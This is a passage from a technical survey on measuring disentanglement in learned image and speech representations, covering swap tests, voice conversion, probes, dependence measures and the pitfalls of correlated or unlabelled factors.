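They then removed components from three trained models. In MUNIT, which translates pictures from one style to another, removing instance normalisation raised the distance correlation between content and style from 0.44 to 0.66, and the content's IOB from 4.36 to 5.01. Both changes suggest that style had leaked into the content maps. In SDNet, which outlines structures in heart scans, the style vector had an IOB of 1.00, the score an empty vector would get. But its distance correlation with the images was 0.43, so it did vary with them. IOB only measures information that reduces pixel error, and the style vector did not reduce it.

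Stronger separation did not always produce better results. The original version of PANet, a model that finds landmarks such as joints in pictures of people, had a distance correlation of 0.65 and scored 0.71 on landmarks. A variant with stronger separation (a correlation of 0.25) scored 0.58, and one with weaker separation (0.76) scored 0.47. Liu and colleagues conclude that partial separation works best. The variants also differ in their decoders and training, so separation may not be the cause of the differences in score.

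Distance correlation tests whether two parts of a code depend on each other in any way, whereas cross-over prediction tests whether a part reveals one named factor. Bach and colleagues ran both kinds of test on their model of handwritten digits, but they replaced distance correlation with another measure of dependence between the parts, computed among pictures of the same digit. Training against a digit classifier worked best against the probe but barely changed the dependence measure, which went from 0.0037 to 0.0044. Adding a penalty on the dependence itself lowered the measure to 0.0016, but the digit could still be recovered 40% of the time.

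## Testing disentanglement by swapping parts of codes

In a swap test, the evaluator exchanges one part of the code between two inputs, decodes the mixture and checks which factors moved and which stayed. This shows how the decoder uses the code, whereas probes and distance correlations measure only what the code contains. Repainting an object or changing the voice in a recording depends on both.

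### The procedure

Suppose an encoder turns each picture into a code with a colour part and a shape part, and the two inputs are a red circle and a blue square. The evaluator joins the colour part of the square's code to the shape part of the circle's code and decodes the mixture, which should give a blue circle. A red circle would mean that the decoder took both colour and shape from the shape part, and a blue square would mean that it took both from the colour part.

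Szabó, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Challenges in Disentangling Independent Factors of Variation*, write this requirement as an equation. They assume that some process f produces each input x from two factors, v and c. Nv(x) and Nc(x) are the two parts of the code, and Dec is the decoder. A correct swap satisfies

Dec(Nv(x1), Nc(x2)) = f(v1, c2)

for every pair of inputs.

When testing a swap on synthetic images, the evaluator can render the correct output and compare the model's output with it. Recordings usually have no such reference, because nobody recorded the second speaker reading the first speaker's sentence with the same timing and intonation. Instead, a person, a classifier trained on real examples, or a speaker verifier paired with a speech recogniser has to label the output. The exchanged factor should match the donor (the input that supplies the exchanged part), and every other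 factor should match the source (the input that supplies the rest).

Swapping parts of codes is called recombination for images and voice conversion for speech. In voice conversion, the evaluator combines the content code from one person's recording with the speaker code from another person's. The output should have the first person's words in the second person's voice.

### Image recombination, from inspection to classifiers

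Mathieu, Zhao and colleagues used swaps both to train and to test a model in *Disentangling factors of variation in deep representations using adversarial training* (2016). One part of their code holds a labelled property, such as the identity of a cartoon character, and the other holds everything else, such as the pose. During training, the decoder combines the identity part of one picture with the other part of a second picture, and an extra network penalises results that don't look like real pictures of the first character. To test the model, they inspected grids of swapped images by eye, with the identity taken from the top row and everything else from the left column. They judged the swaps good on handwritten digits and cartoon characters but worse on photographs of toys, where aeroplanes came out badly.

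They also trained a classifier on each part. For face photographs of 28 people, the error in identifying the person was 0.08% from the identity part and 96.4% from the other part, the same as random guessing.

Hadad, Wolf and Shahar (2017), in *Two-Step Disentanglement for Financial Data*, repeated these tests on a simpler model and warned that all of the measures are subjective. They first train an encoder to predict the labels and freeze it, then train a second encoder for everything else, penalizing it whenever a classifier can recover the label from its output. On the same faces, their classifier errors were almost identical to those of the earlier model, at 0.00% and 96.3%. Yet they call their own swapped faces visibly inferior, because the lighting transferred correctly but the head position did not always do so. Two models can therefore have almost the same classifier errors but differ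 in a swap test, because swap results also depend on how well the decoder handles combinations that were rare or absent in training.

Using a trained classifier to judge the swapped outputs makes the test repeatable. In *Multifactor Sequential Disentanglement via Structured Koopman Autoencoders*, Berman, Naiman and Azencot (2023) tested a model on short animations of cartoon characters. For each batch of 256 test clips, an automatic procedure found the directions in the code that controlled hair colour. Berman and colleagues replaced the values along those directions with values from randomly chosen donor clips, decoded the results and compared a pretrained classifier's labels for them with the donors' labels. Hair colour matched the donor in most clips, as it should. Skin colour matched in only 16.25%, close to the 1 in 6 expected by chance if the swap leaves skin colour unchanged.

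Pants did worse, matching the donor's colour in 35.5% of clips after a hair swap and 30.6% after a skin swap. If pants also come in six colours, that is about twice the chance rate, which suggests that some of the pants colour moved with the hair and skin. Comparing labels only with the donor's also doesn't show whether the skin stayed the same, because a decoder that painted it a random colour would match the donor one time in six as well. Comparing them with the source's would show this.

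In another test, Berman and colleagues kept the motion of each clip and resampled the character's appearance. The classifier recognised the original motion in 100% of the cartoon clips, but in only 77.45% of the clips of filmed facial expressions. Both the model's and the classifier's errors contribute to that drop, since a classifier also makes more mistakes on harder data.

### What a swap reveals that a probe cannot

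In the digit model described in the previous section, a probe recovered the digit from the style part every time, but the decoder might still have ignored that information. To check, Bach and colleagues combined the digit part of one test picture with the style part of a picture of a different digit and decoded the result. A separate classifier, trained only on real pictures and 99.4% accurate on real test digits, labeled the outputs. In 96.5% of the swaps, the classifier identified the output as the digit in the picture that supplied the style, so the decoder was taking the digit almost entirely from the part meant for slant and thickness.

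One objection is that the decoder was trained only on pairs whose two parts came from the same picture, so a mismatched pair could produce arbitrary output. Bach and colleagues measured how far each pair lay from the training pairs, in units of the distance for two parts of one picture. Pairs from two pictures of the same digit lay 1.2 units away and kept the digit, while pairs from different digits lay 2.1 units away and mostly lost it. When they gradually shifted the style part from a same-digit donor to a different-digit donor, the output changed digit about 38% of the way along, well before the pair was as unfamiliar as a full mismatch. They concede that this doesn't fully answer the objection, but unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the result.

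Swaps also expose a decoder that ignores one part of the code, which Szabó and colleagues call the shortcut problem. They trained a model on rendered cars with reconstruction as the only objective, and swaps became worse as the viewpoint part grew from 2 numbers to 16 and then 128. A large viewpoint part can hold the whole picture, so the decoder can reconstruct it without the part that describes the car, and replacing that part changes nothing.

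A third fault can pass even the off-diagonal probes. Suppose there are two cars, each seen equally often from every angle. The viewpoint part stores the angle for one car and the angle with its sign reversed for the other. A probe given only this number has to guess which car is in the picture. But if the first car faces 30 degrees to the left, moving its viewpoint part to the second car makes the second car face 30 degrees to the right. Szabó and colleagues call this the reference ambiguity. They saw wrongly transferred viewpoints when the cars stood in front of photographs, but none when the background was white.

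### Voice conversion

In *Kanade*, Huang, McIntosh and colleagues (2026) ran the same swap test on a range of speech codecs, models that compress audio into a short code and rebuild the audio from it. Most of these codecs store the words as a stream of discrete symbols called tokens and store other information, such as the voice, separately. For each of 1,000 pairs of recordings, they combined the content tokens from a source speaker with everything else from a target speaker and decoded the result.

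A speech recogniser measured how many words were wrong. A speaker verifier was tested on distinguishing real recordings of the target speaker from converted ones, so a higher equal error rate (EER) is better here, and 50% would mean that the verifier did no better than chance. Listeners also rated the voice's similarity to the target's on a scale up to 100. The table shows selected results, with FreeVC, a system built only for voice conversion, as a reference.

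| System | Word error rate | Verifier's EER | Similarity for listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeVC | 0.6% | 29.0% | 74.5 |
| TiCodec | 0.5% | 5.4% | 68.0 |
| FACodec | 0.7% | 15.2% | 62.6 |
| BiCodec | 1.2% | 18.5% | 71.4 |
| SpeechTokenizer | 74.7% | 10.6% | 35.0 |
| Mimi | 120.3% | 38.5% | 81.7 |
| Kanade, 25 tokens per second | 0.7% | 30.7% | 77.1 |

Mimi has the best voice scores in the table but the worst word error rate. This rate can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors. According to Huang and colleagues, Mimi's output was nearly the target speaker's original recording, with the source's words almost gone. A test of the voice alone would have ranked it first. TiCodec, FACodec and BiCodec keep the words but don't fully change the voice.

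A bad swap doesn't show which part of the code caused the problem, so Huang and colleagues also trained speaker classifiers on the separate parts of three of these codecs and their own. With FACodec, the classifier identified 76.8% of speakers from the content tokens and 0.3% from the part meant for the voice, so the content tokens carried the source speaker's voice along with the words. With BiCodec, it identified only 0.5% from the content tokens, but it also identified just 27.0% from the voice part, compared with 78.6% for Kanade. BiCodec's weak voice transfer may therefore have more to do with a voice part that is hard to read than with leakage into the content.

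Kanade's swaps are as good as those of dedicated converters, but a verifier trained on its content tokens alone still had an EER of 36.2%, clearly better than guessing. Some of this speaker information may be unavoidable, because the tokens are meant to keep intonation and rhythm, which differ between speakers. *Reducing Speaker Residual by Considering Pinhole Effect in Voice Anonymization* (2026) trained a speaker classifier on each stream of information inside several anonymisation systems, because a verifier applied to the finished speech cannot locate the remaining speaker information. The classifier reached 78.7% accuracy from the pitch contour alone, which shows how much intonation can reveal about a speaker.

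The classifiers also miss information that is in the codes. Kanade's two parts together contain everything in the voice part, but the classifier identified fewer speakers from both parts (71.0%) than from the voice part alone (78.6%).

### Why a perfect swap can hide a leak

Szabó and colleagues define a clean code, in which each part holds one factor, separately from a correct swap. Swaps can easily be correct even when the code is not clean. Suppose Nv stores v and an exact copy of c, Nc stores c, and the decoder reads v from Nv and c from Nc. Every swap then gives exactly the right output because the decoder does not use the copy of c in Nv, even though c has leaked completely into Nv.

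Training on swaps encourages a decoder to ignore leaked information if that information often contradicts the correct output, because ignoring it improves the training score. The encoder has no comparable reason to remove the information. A swap test on such a model repeats its training task, so a good result is weak evidence that the code itself is free of leaked information.

Even if voice conversion works, publishing the content code as anonymous is risky, because the code may still contain speaker information that the original decoder ignored but a new model can learn to use.

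### The acoustic teleportation codec

This blind spot is clearest in a codec that separates speech from the sound of the room. In *Acoustic Teleportation via Disentangled Neural Audio Codec Representations*, Grundhuber, Halimeh and Habets (2025) built the codec to give a voice recorded in one room the room acoustics of another recording. At each time step, the encoder outputs 128 numbers, 64 for the speech and 64 for the acoustics.

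Grundhuber and colleagues compared several mixtures of training tasks. In one task, the decoder rebuilds the original recording. In another, the acoustic half of the code is set to zero and the decoder must produce the speech without reverberation. The swap task combines the speech half of one recording's code with the acoustic half of another's. The correct output, the first recording's speech in the second recording's room, is available because the rooms are simulated.

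Grundhuber and colleagues tested disentanglement by swapping the acoustic halves of the codes between pairs of recordings and estimating the reverberation time, the time a sound takes to fade by 60 decibels. Most pairs exchanged reverberation times as intended, though sound quality fell as the difference between the rooms grew. They also plotted the codes with t-SNE, a method that draws long codes as points on a plane. The acoustic halves grouped by room and the speech halves by speaker. They took these results as evidence of effective disentanglement but noted that some leakage remained.

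Grundhuber and Habets measured that leakage in *Beyond Cross-Reconstruction* (June 2026). They froze the encoders of all the codec's versions, averaged each half over time to get 64 numbers per recording, and trained identical small probes on the two halves. One probe identified the speaker from a fixed set of 100, using about 7,800 training recordings. Another estimated three properties of the room: the reverberation time, the clarity (how much of the sound energy arrives in the first 50 milliseconds) and the ratio of direct to reflected sound. The room probe was tested on speakers and rooms that were not in its training data.

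| | Speech half | Acoustic half |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker accuracy, code rounded with 8 codebooks | 83.1% | 26.3% |
| Speaker accuracy, code not rounded | 86.5% | 45.7% |
| Correlation with reverberation time, versions with a shortened acoustic half | 0.752 to 0.870 | 0.895 to 0.915 |

The first row gives a gap of 56.8 percentage points, and Grundhuber and Habets describe speaker identity as effectively confined to the speech half. That description is too generous, because the acoustic half, which should contain nothing about the speaker, gives an accuracy roughly 26 times the 1% expected from guessing among 100 speakers. The probe on the acoustic half removes about a quarter of the guessing error, compared with 83% for the probe on the speech half. Rounding the code clearly helped, since the acoustic half's accuracy was 45.7% without it.

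Part of the 26.3% may come from recording conditions rather than the speaker's voice. The study assumes that the original recordings contain no room sound, but if some speakers used a distinctive microphone or a slightly echoing room, the acoustic half should encode those conditions. A probe could then recognise the speakers by their equipment or room. Testing on the same people recorded with different microphones would distinguish the two explanations.

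Room information leaks more obviously. The correlation between the true reverberation time and the estimate from the speech half stayed above 0.75 in the rounded versions. In the versions with a shortened acoustic half, the speech half's correlation was at most about 0.16 below the acoustic half's. However, the data make a high correlation easy to reach. Each sentence appears in one room with a reverberation time below 0.25 seconds and another between 0.4 and 1.2 seconds. If the times were spread evenly within each range, a probe that could only tell short from long would already have a correlation of about 0.89. The speech half may therefore contain only rough information about the room, though that is still a leak. The acoustic half contains more precise information. The best version's probe used it to estimate the reverberation time with a typical error of 0.094 seconds, compared with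 0.082 and 0.087 seconds for networks trained specifically for this task.

Grundhuber and Habets attribute the asymmetry to the training objective. When training combines one person's speech half with another person's acoustic half, the decoder must take the voice from the speech half. Any trace of the other speaker in the acoustic half can only interfere with decoding, so training penalises that trace. They argue that no task similarly penalises room information in the speech half. If the speech half redundantly describes its original room, the decoder ignores that description once it receives a different acoustic half.

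The evidence fits the first part of this account, because versions trained without swaps showed no significant speaker gap between the two halves of the code. But the second part also applies to speakers. In the same swap, the speech half describes the wrong room and the acoustic half describes the wrong speaker, and the decoder could learn to ignore either wrong description. The objective explains why a leak can survive training, but it doesn't fully explain why more information about the room survives than about the speaker.

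Another possible reason is that the decoder has to remove the first room's echo from the speech before it can add the second room's, so information about the first room would be useful to it rather than redundant. Grundhuber and Habets suggest adding a network that tries to predict the room from the speech half and training the encoder to make its predictions fail. That would show whether the codec can work without room information in the speech half.

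Measures of sound quality would not have revealed any of this. A version trained to reconstruct recordings and remove reverberation, without swaps, scored competitively on quality but showed no detectable separation of speakers. The probes can also understate the leak, because they are small and are given only an average over time. The study did not test whether the acoustic half contains any of the words.

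### Taking the speaker's identity away from the decoder

Many voice conversion systems give the decoder the speaker's identity directly, as a label or a sample of the voice. *A Comprehensive Study of Content Representations for Speech Synthesis* (Torres, Roebel and Obin, September 2026) explains why this makes conversion a poor test of the content code. During training, the decoder receives the content code of a recording together with the identity of the person who made it. If the content code also contains information about the voice, the decoder may still rely mostly on the identity it was given. When the evaluator later supplies a different identity, the voice changes to match, so the test doesn't reveal the voice information in the content code.

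Torres and colleagues removed the second source and trained the same generator, with about 67 million parameters, once for each content code, using that code as its only input. Because the generator is trained to reproduce the original speech, it benefits from any trace of the voice in the code. It has to fill in whatever the code leaves open, so a code that specifies only the words would produce the right sentence in some plausible voice.

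This turns the decoder into a kind of probe whose output people can hear. Torres and colleagues used a speaker verifier to compare the generated speech with real recordings of the original speaker. Here, an EER near 50% means the method could detect no voice information in the code, whereas in the codec test above it meant a convincing imitation of the target. They also predicted the original speaker's gender from the generated voice, a task on which always guessing the more common gender scores 52.9%. Finally, they compared a recogniser's transcripts of the original and generated speech.

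| Content code | Speaker EER | Gender accuracy | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT, layer 6 | 1.3% | 98.7% | 0.5% |
| HuBERT, grouped into 256 symbols | 36.1% | 78.4% | 2.3% |
| ContentVec | 16.3% | 91.0% | 0.6% |
| Autoencoder on HuBERT, 256 symbols | 15.7% | 99.2% | 1.1% |
| Speech recogniser, continuous code | 8.6% | 99.0% | 0.7% |
| Speech recogniser, 256 symbols | 46.6% | 53.0% | 2.7% |
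| Phoneme probabilities | 40.0% | 74.9% | 2.0% |

Broadly, some codes let the generator nearly rebuild the original recording, including the voice, while others hide most of the speaker's identity. ContentVec is closer to the first group, although it had the lowest speaker residue in Li and colleagues' test, where the classifier could also use a speaker code. Without a speaker code, the generator recovered enough of the voice from ContentVec for the verifier to recognise the speaker much of the time.

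Torres and colleagues conclude that removing the speaker's voice from a code takes both a linguistic training target and a tight limit on capacity. The speech recogniser's continuous code was trained to predict the transcript, but its EER was only 8.6%. Restricting the same kind of model to 256 symbols raised the EER to 46.6%. Reducing the continuous code from 256 numbers to 8 had a similar effect, raising it to 39.7%. The autoencoder also had 256 symbols but was trained only to rebuild the HuBERT codes, and its EER was 15.7%.

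Their own results complicate this. The grouped HuBERT codes were trained without transcripts but still reached 36.1%. A tight limit alone can therefore remove much of a speaker's identity, though these codes kept far more information about gender than the recogniser's symbols did. The phoneme probabilities show the same pattern, with an EER of 40.0% but a gender accuracy of 74.9%, so EER alone would make them look nearly anonymous. *Beyond EER* recommends testing for such partial traits separately. Across five systems for disguising a speaker's identity, it found that its five measures of privacy and intelligibility captured different aspects of performance.

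Hiding the speaker also reduced accuracy somewhat. The word error rate was 2.7% with the recogniser's 256 symbols, compared with 0.5% with the original HuBERT codes. Torres and colleagues listened to the errors and found that most began in the encoder, which assigned fast or unusual speech to the wrong sounds, so the generator produced fluent speech with the wrong words.

The test would still miss a leak that the generator fails to use. To check for this, Torres and colleagues trained a generator three times as large on two of the codes. The EER went from 36.1% to 34.8% for the grouped HuBERT codes and from 46.6% to 47.7% for the recogniser's symbols. Both changes are small compared with the differences between codes. They still treat the results as a lower bound on what each code contains, since a better generator or verifier might recover more. They did not run listening tests.

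## What a cross-over result proves

Suppose a speech model passes the cross-over test perfectly. The speaker part of its code identifies the speaker every time and only guesses at the words, and the words part does the reverse. The usual conclusion is that the model has factorised its recordings, meaning that each part holds one factor and the two parts are statistically independent. That inference rests on five premises:

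1. Each part predicts its own factor.
2. Each part fails to predict the other factor.
3. The probes could have found the information if it was there.
4. The factors are independent in the test data.
5. The labels cover every relevant factor.

The cross-over table gives evidence only for the first two. The others depend on the probe, the test data and the labels. Even when all five hold, the two parts can depend on each other.

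### Failure at guessing level

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) starts with the example of an intercepted encrypted message. Mathematically, the message holds full information about an opponent's plans, because unlimited computation would decrypt it, but a reader with ordinary computing power learns nothing from it. The paper therefore measures information relative to a family of predictors, by how much the code improves the predictions that family can make. With no limits on the family, the measure equals mutual information.

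When a probe does no better than guessing, this shows only that probes of its kind can't extract the factor. For example, the words part might contain two numbers, each 0 or 1, that are equal for one speaker and different for the other. Neither number alone is informative about the speaker. Logistic regression adds up a separate contribution from each number, so it can only guess, while a small neural network can identify the speaker every time.

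A probe that reads the speaker accurately from the speaker part may still miss speaker information in the words part, because the two parts may store it in different formats. Evaluators can repeat the off-diagonal tests, such as reading the speaker from the words part, with larger and larger probes until accuracy stops rising. They can also add a weak trace of the speaker to the words part and check that the probe finds it.

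Larger probes need more training data, so failure by a large probe trained on only a few hundred examples is weak evidence too. Joshi and colleagues recommend at least 500 samples when the code is a nonlinear function of the factors, even for R², the score least prone to false alarms in their tests.

### How many recordings a null result needs

The size of the test set also limits what a failure shows. With 1,000 test recordings from two equally common speakers, chance alone can move the measured accuracy by about 3 points in either direction, so a result of 50% is compatible with a true accuracy of 53%. Even that small excess could come from a words part that identifies the speaker with certainty in 6% of recordings and reveals nothing about the speaker in the rest.

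A significance test checks whether a probe's accuracy is too far above guessing to be luck. At the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the test needs about 1,700 recordings to detect a true accuracy of 53% four times out of five. With 100 recordings, it would miss this leak roughly 85% of the time, and a paper could report "no significant leakage" because its test set was small. The upper end of the confidence interval is more informative because it gives the largest leak consistent with the data.

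Testing many cells causes the opposite problem. If a code has 20 clean off-diagonal cells and the evaluator runs an independent test on each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) recommends the Bonferroni–Holm correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on. The correction also makes each test less sensitive, so it is a poor choice for someone mainly worried about missing a leak.

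### When factors correlate in the test data

Suppose half the test pictures are red and half blue, and half show circles and half squares, but 80% of the red objects are circles and 80% of the blue ones are squares. A colour part that stores only the colour can then be used to predict the shape with 80% accuracy, by predicting "circle" for red and "square" for blue. This removes 60% of the guessing error, which looks like heavy leakage even though the code is perfect.

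Testing whether the parts are independent gives the same false alarm. Colour and shape share 0.28 bits in this test set, so if one part fully determines colour and the other shape, the parts must share at least 0.28 bits. Training a model to make its parts independent therefore forces it to discard information. Funke, Vicol and colleagues worked this out in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) for a small linear problem with two noisy attributes whose correlation was 0.8 in training and 0 in testing.

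| Training objective | Variance explained, correlation 0.8 | Variance explained, correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the attributes | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Predict, with independent parts | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| Predict, with parts independent once an attribute is known | 90.9% | 90.9% |

The first model used the correlation to compensate for noise, so it got worse when the correlation disappeared. The last model allowed the parts to share only what the attributes share, and its performance did not change.

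The same idea corrects the measurement. In the example, the right baseline for predicting shape from the colour part is the 80% that the true colour label achieves, not 50%. The evaluator can also change the correlation after training the probe, following Funke and colleagues' proposal to measure disentanglement by prediction under a shifted correlation. If the colour part encodes only colour, the probe's accuracy on shape falls to 50% on pictures where colour and shape are uncorrelated, and to 20% on pictures where they mismatch 80% of the time. If the colour part contains an exact copy of the shape, accuracy stays at 100%.

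Yao and colleagues turned the conditional idea into a score called T-MEX. For each part and each factor, a statistical test checks whether the part still carries information about the factor once all the other factors are known. T-MEX counts the part-factor pairs where the result differs from the intended pattern, so 0 is best. They tried it on simulated data in which some factors cause others. One part was meant to hold only the factor Z1. The averages below come from 50 datasets of 4,096 samples.

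| Model | T-MEX | R² for Z1 | R² for Z2 | R² for Z3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well trained | 0.12 | 0.998 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Insufficiently trained | 1.18 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Z2 and Z3 mixed in on purpose | 2.00 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

An ordinary cross-over test would rank the deliberately corrupted part as the cleanest of the three because it predicts Z2 and Z3 worst, whereas T-MEX ranks it last. The well-trained model's score of 0.12 is about what false alarms alone would produce, since two cells should be empty and each has a 5% chance of being flagged by mistake.

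The conditional test needs labels for the other factors and some variation in a factor that the others don't explain. In Joshi and colleagues' circuit example, the temperature exactly determines the resistance. A part that stores only the temperature therefore predicts the resistance perfectly, and no data from that circuit can show whether the part stores temperature or resistance.

### Models trained on correlated data

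Correlation in the training data can entangle the code itself, whereas correlation in the test data only makes a disentangled code look entangled. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, studied the effect of training data with 4,260 models. They took image sets whose factors vary independently and resampled them so that one pair of factors correlated, such as object size and viewing angle in 3D Shapes. The pairs of values then cluster around a straight line. The parameter σ sets the cluster's width as a fraction of the factors' range, so a smaller σ means a stronger correlation.

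Träuble and colleagues trained 180 models without labels for each dataset and strength, using six kinds of VAE, each with six settings and five random starts. To measure how entangled each pair of factors was, they used boosted trees to estimate how important each dimension was for each factor. They then deleted links between dimensions and factors when the importance was below a threshold, and recorded the highest threshold at which the two factors were still connected through shared dimensions. A higher recorded threshold means the pair is harder to separate.

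| Pair of factors | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Shapes, size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 3D Shapes, median of the other pairs | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 2D Shapes, orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Robot-arm pictures, two directions of movement | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

The effect is large on 3D Shapes and small on the other two sets. In the strongly correlated 3D Shapes models, one dimension typically followed size and angle as they rose together, and another followed deviations from that trend. This resembles the sum-and-difference code from the earlier sections. It arises because a VAE's training favours independent dimensions, and two correlated factors can't each have their own dimension if the dimensions must be independent. Träuble and colleagues prove, under some technical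 conditions, that a model with independent dimensions can match the distribution of correlated data perfectly only if its code is entangled.

Averaged over all factors, the usual disentanglement scores showed no clear trend with the strength of the correlation, whether or not the factors were correlated in the test images. When Träuble and colleagues scored only the two correlated factors, DCI tracked the entanglement, but the other scores showed a weak trend or none. The researchers think averaging partly explains why the overall scores did not reveal the entanglement, because 3D Shapes has six factors and so 15 pairs, and one entangled pair has little effect on the average.

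This weakens a more recent claim of robustness to correlation. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) trained a new method on 3D Shapes with one, two or three correlated pairs of factors at σ = 0.1, and DCI fell only from 0.837 to about 0.80. But DCI varied by about 0.1 between the three runs even without correlation, and it was averaged over all factors, like the scores that missed the entanglement in the earlier study.

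A few labels can remove much of the entanglement. Träuble and colleagues used 100 labelled pictures to fit a linear regression that replaced the two entangled dimensions with predictions of the two factors. This lowered the entanglement score from 0.38 to 0.17 at σ = 0.2, and from 0.26 to 0.10 at σ = 0.4. Using 10,000 labels barely improved on that. The method works less well for factors without a natural order, such as colour.

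*Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* trained 36 encoders on each of three image sets and tested how closely each score's ranking of the encoders matched their ranking by accuracy on a prediction task with little data. When the factors were independent, most scores matched the accuracy ranking moderately well or better. As the factors became more dependent, the match dropped sharply, except for the paper's own sufficiency score. That exception is less impressive than it sounds because sufficiency measures how much of a factor's information the best single dimension holds, and the task was to predict factors from a single dimension.

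### When one factor causes another

In a common simulated dataset, the angle of a pendulum and the position of a lamp determine the length and position of the pendulum's shadow. Ong, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders*, declined to report the interventional robustness score on this dataset and on a similar one about flowing water. They argue that moving the pendulum has to change the representation of its shadow, so the score would penalise a model for learning the physics correctly. They did report it for CANDLE, a set of realistic rendered scenes. Its factors correlate because some large objects don't fit into some indoor scenes, but they don't cause each other.

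The objection is strongest when the evaluator moves the pendulum and lets the shadow follow. But the evaluator is supposed to hold the target factor fixed when computing the score. If that factor is the shadow's length, a dimension that stores only the length would not change. Suitable pictures are hard to find, because either the lamp would have to move to compensate for each change in the pendulum's angle, or the pictures would have to be physically impossible and unlike anything in the training data.

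A part of the representation that holds only the shadow's length should still predict the pendulum's angle better than guessing. The ideal cross-over accuracy is therefore what the true shadow length would give.

### Factors missing from the labels

Suppose a speech dataset was recorded with two microphones and nobody noted which one made each recording. If both parts of the code store which microphone was used, the cross-over table will still look perfect, because it has no column for the microphone. For this reason, *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations* argues that DCI's three properties suit only toy datasets, in which the labelled factors explain everything. A dimension may contain unlabelled information even when all three scores are perfect.

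*Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* compared several scores by adding irrelevant noise to an otherwise perfect code, and only its own minimality score fell. Minimality is the share of a dimension's information that concerns its factor. Measuring it requires no label for the irrelevant information, but the score can't show whether that information is also in another part of the code.

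Unlabelled variation can also create false alarms. Hu and Chen (2026), in *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations*, describe motion data labelled by activity and user. "Walking" includes both strolling and brisk walking, and some users rarely walk briskly. In one of their illustrations, two hidden modes are equally common, but each occurs with a particular value of the other attribute 75% of the time. An activity part that records the mode would then predict which of two users is walking with 75% accuracy, although it contains only details of the activity. Conditioning on the activity label doesn't help, because the correlation lies within a single activity. Hu and Chen estimate the missing mode labels by clustering the activity codes during training. They warn that if a cluster mixes two modes, training erases the difference between them.

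### A bit that neither part reveals

The last gap remains even if the probes are perfect, the factors are independent and every factor has a label. Let s be one of two speakers and c one of two words, each coded as 0 or 1. Let k be a random bit that is independent of both, such as which of two microphones made the recording. The operation XOR gives 0 if two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. Suppose the two parts of the code are

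A = (s, k) and B = (c, s XOR k)

A gives the speaker directly and contains nothing about the word, while B gives the word directly. The second number in B equals k for one speaker and the opposite of k for the other. Since k is 0 half the time, that number is 0 half the time for both speakers, so no probe on B can predict the speaker better than chance, however strong it is or however much data it has. Every cell of the cross-over table is therefore ideal. Labelling the microphone, k, doesn't help the cross-over test, because A predicts k perfectly and B predicts it at 50%. The label does help T-MEX, because B reveals the speaker once the word and the microphone are known. Without it, the code passes T-MEX too.

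Yet A and B share one bit, since s and k determine the second number in B. Only eight of the 16 conceivable combinations of A and B occur, so a user who generates new recordings by choosing A and B independently will produce an impossible pair half the time. Someone who publishes B as anonymous also reveals the speaker to anyone who knows which microphone made the recording.

A test of dependence between the parts detects this. *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations* calls two parts fully separable only if their mutual information is zero, and here it is 1 bit. An evaluator can train a classifier to tell real pairs, with A and B from the same recording, from shuffled pairs. Real pairs always obey the XOR rule and shuffled pairs obey it half the time, so the best possible accuracy is 75%, compared with 50% if the parts were independent. The classifier has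 to be flexible enough to learn the rule, and logistic regression is not. Correlating each number in A with each number in B also misses the dependence, because every such correlation is zero. Distance correlation, which compares whole parts, detects it, with a value of about 0.44.

Probing the parts jointly is less dependable. *Conditional probing* (2021) trains one probe on a baseline representation and another on the baseline joined to the representation under study, then compares their performance. With all of A as the baseline, adding B doesn't improve predictions of the speaker, because A already contains the speaker. With only k as the baseline, adding B raises accuracy from 50% to 100%. So the method works here only if the evaluator happens to choose the right piece of A as the baseline. Joint probes are better at finding a part whose meaning depends on the other part, such as the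 viewpoint code that reverses its sign for one of two cars. Adding the part that identifies the car makes the angle readable.

A part that holds nothing useful also passes a dependence test, so the evaluator must still check that each part predicts its factor. Correlated factors make even clean parts dependent, so the evaluator should measure the dependence that remains once one of the factors is known. This remaining dependence is zero for a clean code in the 80% example, but still 1 bit for the XOR code.

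### Which test detects which failure

Even if a representation has independent parts, they may not give independent control over concepts. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied two language models using sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Each linear probe predicted its own concept well and the others only at chance. Features extracted by sparse autoencoders mostly responded to one concept each, but changing one of them inside a model often affected several concepts. Testing for this requires an intervention such as a swap, though a swap misses information that the decoder ignores.

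In the table, "conditional" means that the test has to take the correlation between the factors into account.

| Situation | Prediction test | Swap test | Dependence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A part lacks its own factor | Detects | Usually detects | Misses |
| A part also holds a readable copy of the other factor | Detects | Only if the decoder uses it | Detects |
| The copy is in a form the probe can't read | Misses | Only if the decoder uses it | Only if the test is flexible enough |
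| Both parts hold the same unlabelled factor | Misses | Misses unless someone checks that factor | Detects |
| The parts share a bit through XOR | Misses unless k is labelled and held fixed | Only if the decoder uses the rule | Detects if flexible enough |
| One part's meaning depends on the other | Weak score on the part's own factor | Detects | Can miss |
| Clean code, correlated factors | False alarm unless conditional | Usually correct, but rare combinations may decode badly | False alarm unless conditional |

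## What image and audio models assume

The tests described so far score a code after training. Unlabelled data are never enough to determine which code is disentangled, so whether training can produce a good code depends on what the model's designers assume.

### The impossibility theorem

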